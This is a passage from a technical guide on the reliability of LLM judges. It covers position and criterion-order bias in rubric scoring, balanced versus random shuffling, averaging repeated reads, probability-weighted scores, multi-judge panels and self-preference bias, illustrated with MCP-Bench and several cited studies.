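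People's scores for separate qualities also influence each other, which psychologists call the halo effect. In one comparison on essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* found that no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per call in its main tests because of concern about halo effects. Even then, the judge can favour a score option because of its place in the list.

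An evaluator could separate the two possible causes of criterion-order bias by varying the order of the criteria in the prompt and the order of the scores in the reply independently. If a score changes when only the prompt order changes, the criterion's position in the prompt matters. If it changes when only the reply order changes, earlier scores are the more likely cause. For MCP-Bench, the test would also have to vary the order of the written explanations, because the judge writes all six before giving any scores, and an early explanation could influence later ones.

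## Shuffling the prompt: which items and how many orderings

Shuffling a rubric puts a different criterion or score option in the judge's favoured position on each read, although the judge still favours certain positions. This works only for the items the evaluator moves, and it takes several reads.

### How to shuffle a rubric

In a prompt that scores a single run, the evaluator can reorder the axes, the criteria within each axis, and the score options within each criterion. The steps of the trace must stay in chronological order, because otherwise the judge can't tell whether an agent checked a customer's eligibility before or after paying the refund. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, scores each criterion in a separate call, so by default it shuffles only the score options.

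The procedure is:

1. Give every criterion and score option a fixed name, and remove phrases such as "as above" that depend on the order.
2. Generate the orders from a recorded seed, a number that makes a random generator produce the same sequence again.
3. Build one prompt for each order without changing any wording, and list the fields of the reply in that order too.
4. Match each score to its criterion by name.
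5. Save the order along with the scores and the judge's full reply.

Step 4 prevents scores from being recorded under the wrong criteria. Suppose the judge reads MCP-Bench's six criteria in reverse and returns 3, 5, 7, 7, 6 and 6. If a program records these in the usual order, the 3 for parallelism becomes the score for task fulfilment. The mean of all six scores stays the same, so the mistake may go unnoticed, but task completion falls from 6 to 4 and planning rises from 4 to 6. MCP-Bench avoids this because its judge returns each score in a named field. A similar mistake can happen when score options are shuffled. Rao and Callison-Burch avoid it by attaching a number to each option, so the score depends on which option the judge picks, not its position in the list.

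MCP-Bench is less clear about step 3. Its published prompt ends with a reply template that runs from task fulfilment to parallelism. Wang and colleagues describe shuffling the axes and criteria of the rubric but don't mention the template. If the template stays fixed, the judge writes its explanations and scores in the same order on all five reads, and averaging won't remove any influence the earlier answers have on the later ones.

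If the trace comes before the rubric, as it does in MCP-Bench, the evaluator can shuffle the rubric and still get the discount for repeated input. Using the same set of orders for every agent on a task also adds no cost, and it makes the comparison fairer because any remaining order effects will tend to push all the agents' scores in the same direction.

### Counting the orders

MCP-Bench shuffles the three axes and the two criteria within each axis, keeping each pair of criteria together. This allows 3! × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 orders, and each run gets five of them, drawn at random.

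Five random orderings can easily be lopsided. Each axis has a one in three chance of coming first on each read, so the chance that task completion never comes first is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. The chance that at least one of the three axes never comes first is 38%. With six criteria and five reads, every run has at least one criterion that never comes first. This matters less for the leaderboard, where each agent gets 520 reads over 104 tasks and each axis comes first on about 173 of them, than for a developer studying one run, who has only five reads.

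The score bands are not shuffled, so the 9–10 band comes last in every criterion's list on every read. The table of defect rates and the worked examples run from high scores to low, so it is hard to guess whether a preference for the first or last option would raise or lower o4-mini's scores.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly, but the number of reads needed to give every item an equal turn in every position does not:

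| Items shuffled | Possible orders | Fewest reads for equal turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers in a pairwise comparison | 2 | 2 |
| The options of a 5-point scale | 120 | 5 |
| MCP-Bench's criteria, with each axis kept together | 48 | 6 |
| Six criteria in any order | 720 | 6 |
| Twenty yes/no criteria | About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 20 |

### Random orders and balanced rotations

Drawing orders at random leaves the balance to chance. The alternative is to choose a set of orders in which every item appears equally often in every position. Xu and colleagues do this for a 5-point scale with ten rotations:

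| Forward rotations | Reverse rotations |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

Each row moves the first score to the end of the list. Every score appears twice in each position. The five forward rotations alone would put each score in each position equally often, but score 2 comes right after score 1 in four of them. With the reverse rotations added, each score comes before every other score in half of the lists.

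A judge that ignores the text and always picks the last option gives every text a 5 when the scores are listed in the usual ascending order. Over the ten rotations, it gives each text every score twice, for an average of 3. The rotations remove its bias, but its scores are still useless because every text gets the same average. Balancing can only help a judge whose choices also depend on the text.

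Six reads are enough to balance MCP-Bench's criteria, one more than it uses now. This set of orders would do it:

| Read | Order of the criteria |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fulfilment, grounding, tools, parameters, dependencies, parallelism |
| 2 | Tools, parameters, dependencies, parallelism, fulfilment, grounding |
| 3 | Dependencies, parallelism, fulfilment, grounding, tools, parameters |
| 4 | Parallelism, dependencies, parameters, tools, grounding, fulfilment |
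| 5 | Grounding, fulfilment, parallelism, dependencies, parameters, tools |
| 6 | Parameters, tools, grounding, fulfilment, parallelism, dependencies |

Reads 4 to 6 reverse the orders used in reads 1 to 3. Each criterion appears once in each of the six positions, comes before each of the others on three reads, and stays next to its partner from the same axis. With 20 criteria, exact balance would take 20 reads, so random orders are more practical.

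### Which score positions judges favour

Xu and colleagues made about 2.1 million judge calls to measure the effects of order. They used six open-weight judges, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families, and set the temperature to 0 except when testing its effect. Two of their four datasets, MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, have 320 chat answers each. The other two come with human ratings. HANNA has 96 stories rated on six criteria, and SummEval has 400 news summaries rated on four.

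In the first experiment, the judges scored one criterion at a time with the ten rotations. Here is how often they chose the first and last options, where 20% would mean no preference:

| Judge | HANNA: first | HANNA: last | SummEval: first | SummEval: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
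| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference, unlike the smaller model from the same family. Evaluators need to measure each judge's bias before they can correct for it.

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B chose each end of the list more than 20% of the time. This is a problem for a method that needs only two reads, one with the scores in ascending order and one with them in descending order. The method avoids the jumbled lists that Li and colleagues advise against, and it cancels a simple preference for the first or last option. But score 3 stays in the middle on both reads, so a judge that favours both ends will still choose it too rarely.

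Xu and colleagues also varied the number of options. They measured the strength of the preference with Cramér's V, which is 0 if a judge uses all the positions equally and 1 if it always chooses the same one:

V = √(χ² / (N(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of options, N is the number of scores, and χ² measures how far the counts for each position are from equal. The 9-point test used only HANNA and SummEval, so the table includes a 5-point figure for those two datasets, calculated from the published χ² values.

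| Judge | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 5 points, HANNA and SummEval only | 9 points, HANNA and SummEval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.036 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.168 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.158 |
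| Gemma-3-27B | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.220 |

For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options. Xu and colleagues write that Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubles between five and nine points, but part of that increase comes from the change of datasets. When both scales are compared on the same two datasets, the bias rises by half.

Two-option scales also show position bias. V is then the difference between the shares of the two positions, so Gemma-3-27B's 0.172 means a split of about 59% to 41%. This may overstate the bias for yes/no criteria, because Xu and colleagues made their shorter scales by picking evenly spaced descriptions from the 5-point rubric, and a middling story may fit neither of the two that remain. A question such as whether a drive time is within ten minutes of the Google Maps figure leaves much less room for position to affect the answer.

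### What didn't remove the preference

Neither a higher temperature nor more reasoning reliably removed the preference. For GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA, V fell from about 0.08 at low reasoning effort to 0.04 at medium, then rose to 0.05 at high.

To compare prompts, Xu and colleagues used a statistical model that separates three influences on the judge's choice: how well an option fits the text, how much the judge favours that score in general, and a bonus for the option's position. The typical size of the position bonus, in log-odds, was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B, which doubles the odds that the judge will choose an option, and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B, which raises them by 16%.

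Asking the judge to check its answer step by step reduced the bonus by 8%. Showing the judge the score it had given with the usual order and asking it to score the text again reduced the bonus by 6%. Worked examples were the most effective remedy, but even with them, a statistically significant preference remained in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

### The order of the criteria

In the second experiment, the judges scored all of a text's criteria in one call, as MCP-Bench's judge does. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria as they had rotated the score options, using 12 orders for HANNA and 8 for SummEval. For each judge and criterion, they tested whether the same texts received different scores when the criterion's position changed. The differences were statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests.

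The next table shows the gap between a criterion's mean score in its highest-scoring position and in its lowest, in points on a 5-point scale:

| Judge | HANNA: average gap | HANNA: largest gap | SummEval: average gap | SummEval: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
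| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The largest gap, 0.80, is a fifth of the distance from 1 to 5. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for the stories were 0.52 above their overall mean when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. These gaps can't be negative, so chance accounts for some of their size, but the significance tests rule out chance as the whole explanation.

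The order of the score options barely affected GPT-OSS-120B's scores, but moving a criterion shifted them by as much as 0.54 points. Testing a judge for one kind of order bias therefore doesn't rule out the other. MCP-Bench's shuffling is worth doing, but it doesn't correct any bias from keeping the score bands in a fixed order.

The experiment doesn't show why the order of criteria matters. The prompt told judges to evaluate the criteria in the order listed, so each criterion's place in the prompt and its place in the reply changed together. Judges also had to return scores without explanations. MCP-Bench's judge explains its scores before giving them, which might weaken or strengthen the effect.

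### How much shuffling helps

Removing position bias is useful only if it makes the scores more accurate. Xu and colleagues compared balanced orders, random orders, and the usual order repeated, using the same number of reads for each. They measured how well the average scores correlated with human ratings on HANNA and SummEval.

Balanced and random orders did about equally well. When the judges scored one criterion at a time, the difference in correlation was between −0.008 and 0.015, and was indistinguishable from zero in 10 of the 12 judge-dataset combinations. With several criteria in one call, the difference never exceeded 0.02. An evaluator who already has code for random shuffling has little reason to replace it. The six-read design above is still attractive for inspecting a single run, because it guarantees that every criterion gets its turn.

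Balanced orders beat the repeated order more clearly. Balancing the order of score options improved the correlation significantly in 8 of 12 cases, by up to 0.083, and never made it significantly worse. Balancing the order of criteria improved it significantly in 6 of 12 cases. The largest gain for criteria was for GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA, where the correlation rose from 0.201 to 0.290, which is still weak.

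A judge's measured position bias does not reliably predict how much shuffling will help. Xu and colleagues report that these gains go mainly to strongly biased judges, but the published figures fit that only loosely. On HANNA, balancing the score options produced no gain for Gemma-3-12B, which had the second-strongest bias, and the largest gain for Qwen3.5-27B, which had the fourth-strongest.

Three orders drawn from the balanced ten gave 70% of the gain in correlation that all ten produced, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

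These percentages are close to what simple averaging would give. If each order adds an independent error to the score, averaging K orders removes 1 − 1/K of that error's variance, or 67% for three orders, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Three orders would then give 74% of the benefit of ten, and five would give 89%. Correlation doesn't change in exact proportion to variance, but on these figures five orders is a sensible default, and going to ten doubles the number of reads for little gain.

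### Why the repeated reads are a weak comparison

Changing the order balances the positions and also makes the judge's answers vary, and either change could improve the average. Ten reads in the usual order helped little, but this doesn't show that most of the gain comes from removing position bias. At a temperature of 0, those ten reads are nearly identical, so averaging them has little effect.

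Suppose a summary deserves 3.4 and the judge has no position bias. With the usual order, it returns 3 every time, so ten runs average 3.0. With ten different orders, it returns 3 six times and 4 four times, so the average is 3.4. Shuffling improves the average even without any position bias to remove, because the small changes to the prompt make the judge's score vary between 3 and 4.

Xu and colleagues present the difference between balanced and repeated orders as a measure of bias removal, but later attribute the gain from combining different orders to lower variance. Their temperature test suggests that variety helps by itself. Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings on HANNA rose from 0.22 to 0.31 at higher temperatures, while its position bias stayed the same. A better comparison would repeat the usual order at a temperature high enough for the reads to differ.

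Shuffling without averaging means the judge scores each item once, in one random order. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 80 short, synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria each. When they stopped shuffling the score options, the share of labels that exactly matched the reference fell by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 4.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose labels agreed with the reference no better than chance. They ran each version once, so these differences may be noise.

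A single shuffled read wouldn't make individual labels much more accurate, even if the judge had a strong position bias. Shuffling turns an error that affects every item in the same way into one that varies between items. These errors tend to cancel in an agent's average over many tasks, but they aren't reduced in each task's score. A reliable score for one run requires several shuffled reads of that run.

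### When a new order changes the winner

Small differences in scores can change which of several answers an evaluator picks as best. MT-Bench, Vicuna Bench and SummEval each have four answers or summaries for every prompt. Xu and colleagues ranked the four twice, first using scores from balanced orders of the score options and then using scores from the usual order. The top choice changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset, with an average of 27%.

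GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. On average, it did so more often than Gemma-3-27B, the most biased judge, so a preference for certain positions can't be the main cause of the changes. Xu and colleagues point to variation in the scores of individual items.

Ties probably contribute too. Ten near-identical reads in the usual order give average scores close to whole numbers, so two or more of the four answers will often tie for first. Balanced orders give averages such as 3.8 and 4.1, which break the tie. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked tied answers, and if they chose one arbitrarily, some of the changes would reflect that choice rather than a real reversal. They also don't report which of the two winners people preferred, so 27% is not an error rate. The result does show that an evaluator shouldn't rely on one order to choose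 between close answers.

The risk is greatest when a system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, or uses the scores to train a model.

### Testing the order on agent traces

These results may not carry over to agents, because the texts are all short compared with an agent trace and the judges didn't include the leading closed models. Many criteria for agents concern checkable facts, such as whether a tool returned a certain drive time, and position probably affects those scores less than it affects ratings of how surprising a story is. But a judge that has to search a long trace for evidence may be less sure of its scores and easier to sway.

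No published test seems to isolate the effect of rubric order on agent traces. Wang and colleagues came closest when they tested their own pipeline, but they turned on shuffling and averaging together, so their test can't separate the effects of the two. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compares an LLM judge with three psychologists on 100 agent runs, but it keeps the rubric fixed, so it measures agreement under only one version of the prompt.

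An evaluator can fill this gap with a small experiment. For a rubric like MCP-Bench's, take 30 traces and read each one with the six balanced orders, then six more times with the first order, all at the temperature the judge will normally use. This takes 360 calls and answers two separate questions:

- Does a criterion's average score depend on its position? Each criterion appears once in each position for every trace, so the evaluator can compare the six averages directly. If grounding averages 6.3 when it comes first and 5.6 when it comes last, the order is shifting the scores.
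- Do the scores vary more between orders than between repeats? If a criterion's scores for the same trace have a standard deviation of 0.9 across the six orders and 0.5 across the six repeats, the order adds variation beyond the judge's ordinary randomness.

If neither test finds a difference, the evaluator can still shuffle, since it adds almost no compute to repeated reads. If the order matters, the evaluator should run the same experiment on the score options before leaving their order fixed.

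## Averaging repeated scores and combining judge models

To see how much shuffling and averaging can reduce a judge's error, we can split the random error in the earlier formula into two parts and write the score on read r as:

xᵣ = t + b + oᵣ + eᵣ

As before, t is the score the run deserves and b is the judge's stable error. The order effect oᵣ depends on how the rubric was arranged on that read, and the sampling noise eᵣ comes from the randomness in how a language model generates text.

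### What more reads reduce

Averaging K reads with random orders shrinks only the last two terms. Their combined variance falls from σ² to σ²/K because the sum of K independent reads has variance Kσ², and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K². The standard deviation falls to σ/√K, so halving the random error takes four times as many reads.

The five invented reads of the Denver run gave task completion scores of 6.5, 7.0, 6.0, 7.5 and 6.5. Their standard deviation is 0.57, so the standard error of their average is 0.57/√5, or 0.25 points on the 10-point scale. With so few reads, a 95% confidence interval around the average of 6.7 runs from about 6.0 to 7.4. This interval estimates the average this judge would give over endless reads, which may differ from the score the run deserves.

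The next table assumes a stable error of 1 point, and a standard deviation of 0.4 for both the order effect and the sampling noise. The order effect and sampling noise together give a single shuffled read about the same spread as the Denver reads.

| Source of error | One read | Five reads, same order | Five reads, random orders | Unlimited reads, random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
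| Order effect | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Sampling noise | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Typical total error | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The total (root mean square) is the square root of the summed squares. Averaging five shuffled reads more than halves the random error but cuts the total by only about 10%. In the second column, reads in one fixed order vary less than shuffled reads (a standard deviation of 0.40 instead of 0.57), so they look more reliable even though their average is further from the truth.

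### Mean, median or majority vote

The evaluator can combine the reads in other ways than taking the mean. Here are the five task fulfilment scores from the Denver run, then the same scores with the last one replaced by a 1, as if the judge had misread the scale:

| Scores | Mean | Median | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 6, 7, 6 | 6.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 7, 6, 7, 1 | 5.4 | 6 | Tie between 6 and 7 |

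The median protects against a single wild score, but with five reads and normally distributed noise, it varies about 20% more than the mean. It also hides small differences, since two runs that average 5.6 and 6.4 can both have a median of 6. The mean is the better default for scores, provided that someone looks at the outliers.

Majority voting suits yes/no criteria, but it improves accuracy only when the judge is right more often than not. If a judge gives the correct verdict on 80% of independent reads of an item, a majority of five reads will be correct 94% of the time. On a harder item, where each read is correct only 40% of the time, the majority will be correct 32% of the time. Voting makes the judge more consistent in both cases. Keeping the vote count as well as the verdict is useful because a person should probably look at a critical criterion that passed by three votes to two.

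### Temperature 0 and score probabilities

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. At a temperature of 0, it writes the most probable one. A judge that puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7 will return a 6 every time, so its uncertainty doesn't show in the scores. Repeats at temperature 0 may therefore add little, as Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found when they repeated the usual order. Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. Patel and colleagues left it unset for the models they tested because it is fixed in reasoning models.

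If the provider reveals the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the average from one call: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with taking the most probable score. They had four judges evaluate pairs of answers and checked which answer came out ahead. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results for two of the judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, when the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without explaining themselves first:

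| Score used | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Almost all of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores were tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie earned half a point. The mean picked the better answer on 72% of those pairs, which accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 points gained. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1. This shows that fractional scores preserve slight preferences that whole numbers lose, but not that 6.4 is a more accurate score for a single run than 6.

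Asking for an explanation first made the probabilities less informative. GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Llama's accuracy using the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that writing the explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning and removes its initial uncertainty. MCP-Bench's judge also writes an explanation first, so the probabilities in one reply would miss much of the variation between explanations. Scoring repeatedly captures that variation, and a developer can check the explanations.

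*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that probability-weighted scores usually matched human rankings of texts more closely. It tested scales from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

### How much repeated reads vary

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan measured this variation. The study used 29 questions, each with two good answers, and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1, and also scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10.

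On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. The judges were more consistent on easy questions than on hard ones. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten, but each judge also had eight questions on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan calls the repeats identical but also describes randomising the order of the answers, so order effects may explain some of the differences.

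A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time. Three votes raised this to 90%, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 hardest questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. These figures measure how many votes it takes to reproduce the judge's own majority verdict. The study had no human verdicts on these answers, so that majority could be wrong.

The pointwise scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, close to the invented Denver figure. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. An evaluator would need about 23 reads of each answer for a gap of 0.36 to be twice its standard error, and about 80 for a gap of 0.19. An evaluator comparing two agents would usually do better to use those reads on more tasks, since adding tasks also averages out the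 differences between them.

Yagubyan also reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning. This changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions, each with two judges). Repeating the scoring with either prompt would only have made the verdict from that prompt more stable, so the effect of the wording is part of b.

How much of a judge's error is stable varies between models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several votes from each judge at a temperature of 0.7 and measured ρ, the correlation between the votes' errors. In terms of the formula above, ρ is roughly the share of the error variance that comes from b. K votes with correlation ρ are worth as much as this many independent ones:

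K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to fool judges, ρ was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five votes from a Qwen3 judge were therefore worth about 1.0 independent vote, and five from a MiniMax judge were worth about 1.3 to 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

These results suggest scoring each item a few times at first and adding more runs only where the scores disagree. If a judge gives the same verdict in the first five runs, a sixth is unlikely to change the result.

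### The MCP-Bench ablation

Wang and colleagues tested their procedure with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributed. They generated 50 tasks from two servers, WebSearch and Time, instead of using the benchmark's 104. Three OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) judged task completion on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Measure | Without shuffling and averaging | With both |
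|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation between judges | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Human agreement, from 0 to 2 | 1.24 | 1.43 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the three judges' scores for a task divided by their mean. Suppose the judges give a run 4, 5 and 6. The mean is 5, and the squared distances from it are 1, 0 and 1. The standard deviation is the square root of their average, or 0.82. The coefficient is 0.82/5, or 16.3%. Wang and colleagues calculated the coefficient for each of the 50 tasks and averaged the results.

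This coefficient measures disagreement between models, whereas averaging reduces the variation between one model's repeated scores. It also depends on how generous the judges are. If they gave 6, 7 and 8 instead, they would disagree by as much, but the coefficient would be 11.7%. A fall from 16.8% to 15.1% could therefore happen with the same gaps between judges if the new procedure raised the average score by 11%. Wang and colleagues don't report the average scores, so readers can't rule this out.

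For the second measure, three annotators looked at the scores from each version and rated their agreement as 0 (disagree), 1 (partly agree) or 2 (fully agree). This is weaker evidence than having them score the runs themselves and comparing the results, because someone who accepts a 7 as reasonable might also have accepted a 5. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the annotators knew which version had produced a score.

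Neither result has a confidence interval, so the differences could be partly due to chance. The most useful missing condition is five reads in the usual order, which would separate the effect of shuffling from that of averaging. If that condition had also given 15.1%, shuffling would have contributed nothing to the agreement between judges.

A rough calculation shows how much more reads could achieve. This is an illustration, not a result from the paper. It assumes that the average scores didn't change, and that the procedure simply divided each judge's independent noise by five. It also treats the published coefficients as if they were standard deviations. Let S be the stable part of the variance between judges and N the noise in one read:

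- Without the procedure, S + N = 16.8² = 282.
- With it, S + N/5 = 15.1² = 228.

Subtracting gives 0.8N = 54, so N is about 68 and S is about 214. On these assumptions, 76% of the variance between judges was stable disagreement. Ten reads would lower the coefficient from 15.1% to 14.9%, and an unlimited number would lower it to 14.6%. The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the second coefficient had been half a point higher, the stable share would be 83%, and if it had been half a point lower, 69%. In each case, most of the disagreement would remain however often the judges read the trace.

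### Panels of different judges

Averaging reduces the variance from stable disagreement between judges only if it includes different judges. On the figures above, six reads from one judge leave a variance of S + N/6. For the same number of calls, two judges with three reads each leave S/2 + N/6, which is 48% lower, and three judges with two reads each leave S/3 + N/6, which is 63% lower. But this calculation covers only the errors on which judges differ. If every judge misses the same false claim, the panel will agree on a wrong score.

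*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges share their errors. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT, Claude and Qwen. Three of the four tasks concern the logical relationship between short texts and have 100 human labels for each item. The fourth uses answer pairs from RewardBench. The values in the last column come from applying the K_eff formula to the correlation between different judges' errors.

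| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

Adding more judges hardly helps if the average correlation between them stays the same. On MNLI that correlation was 0.39, so even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time.

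The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair, because identifying that judge requires human labels. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random would on average. A panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge when an evaluator can't check the judges against people. If that check is possible, the evaluator should first see whether one judge is clearly better.

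Using judges from different model families makes their errors somewhat more independent, but less than one might expect. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each paired models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling data for online shops, found a clearer benefit, with an error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Its 21 combinations of judge and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Adding a second family is therefore likely to help more than adding a second prompt for the same model. Neither study used agent traces, where judges might share errors for other reasons, such as reading the same faulty summary.

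Judges also differ in how strict they are. Patel and colleagues' five judges differed in average score by up to 8.2 percentage points, but ranked the tested models almost identically. Differences in strictness can distort a ranking when some scores are missing. Suppose a lenient judge typically gives an 8 and a strict one a 6. An agent with both scores averages 7, but an equally good agent that lacks the lenient judge's score gets a 6. Patel and colleagues avoid this by estimating a fixed strictness for each judge and adjusting for it.

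*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to combine a panel's scores: a weighted average, a majority vote on whether the score passes a threshold, and a discussion in which each judge sees earlier judges' opinions before giving its own. Setting the weights requires human labels, and weighting can't correct errors the judges share. In Kohli's tests, weighting judges by their accuracy hardly improved on a simple majority. Liu and colleagues trained a program to choose different weights for each item, which raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.304 with equal weights to 0.383. The best single judge for each dataset and scale averaged 0.341. The program's advantage over that judge could have been due to chance on those ten test settings, and became statistically significant only after they added six more settings.

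Judges that discuss their verdicts are no longer independent, since one may copy another's mistake. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. The largest gains in accuracy, 24 to 32 percentage points, all came from pairing a weak judge with a much stronger one, and the weak judge may simply have adopted the strong one's answer. Accuracy rose by at most 5 points when the judges were of similar strength. The program also recorded "A" whenever it couldn't parse a first-round verdict and didn't log how often this happened, so part of the gain may come from replacing those default answers in later rounds.

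### Judges that favour their own family

o4-mini wrote the MCP-Bench tasks and judges the runs, and the three highest overall scores went to models from the same company, OpenAI: GPT-5 (0.749), o3 (0.715) and gpt-oss-120b (0.692). o4-mini isn't one of the 20 agents, so it never scores its own work, but it may favour related models.

The ranking alone doesn't show bias, because these may be the best agents. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how easily the two get confused. They had judges from four model families compare answers from all four, making 9,312 judgments. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than it supported the others, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The fair test keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge:

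| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

By this measure, Qwen and Yi had the same bias. (Llama's difference reflects rounding.) The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, which statistically accounted for much of the effect. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes the same point about quality, that weak answers from a judge can mask its bias and strong ones can make the bias look larger than it is.

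A detailed rubric doesn't remove judges' bias toward their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Eight of 12 judges were significantly more likely to approve a failing program if they had written it. GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often on its own programs as on those of unrelated models, though it made few mistakes overall. On HealthBench, which has more subjective medical criteria, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel did, while two Llama judges were harder on themselves than on other models. In a separate test of instruction-following, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

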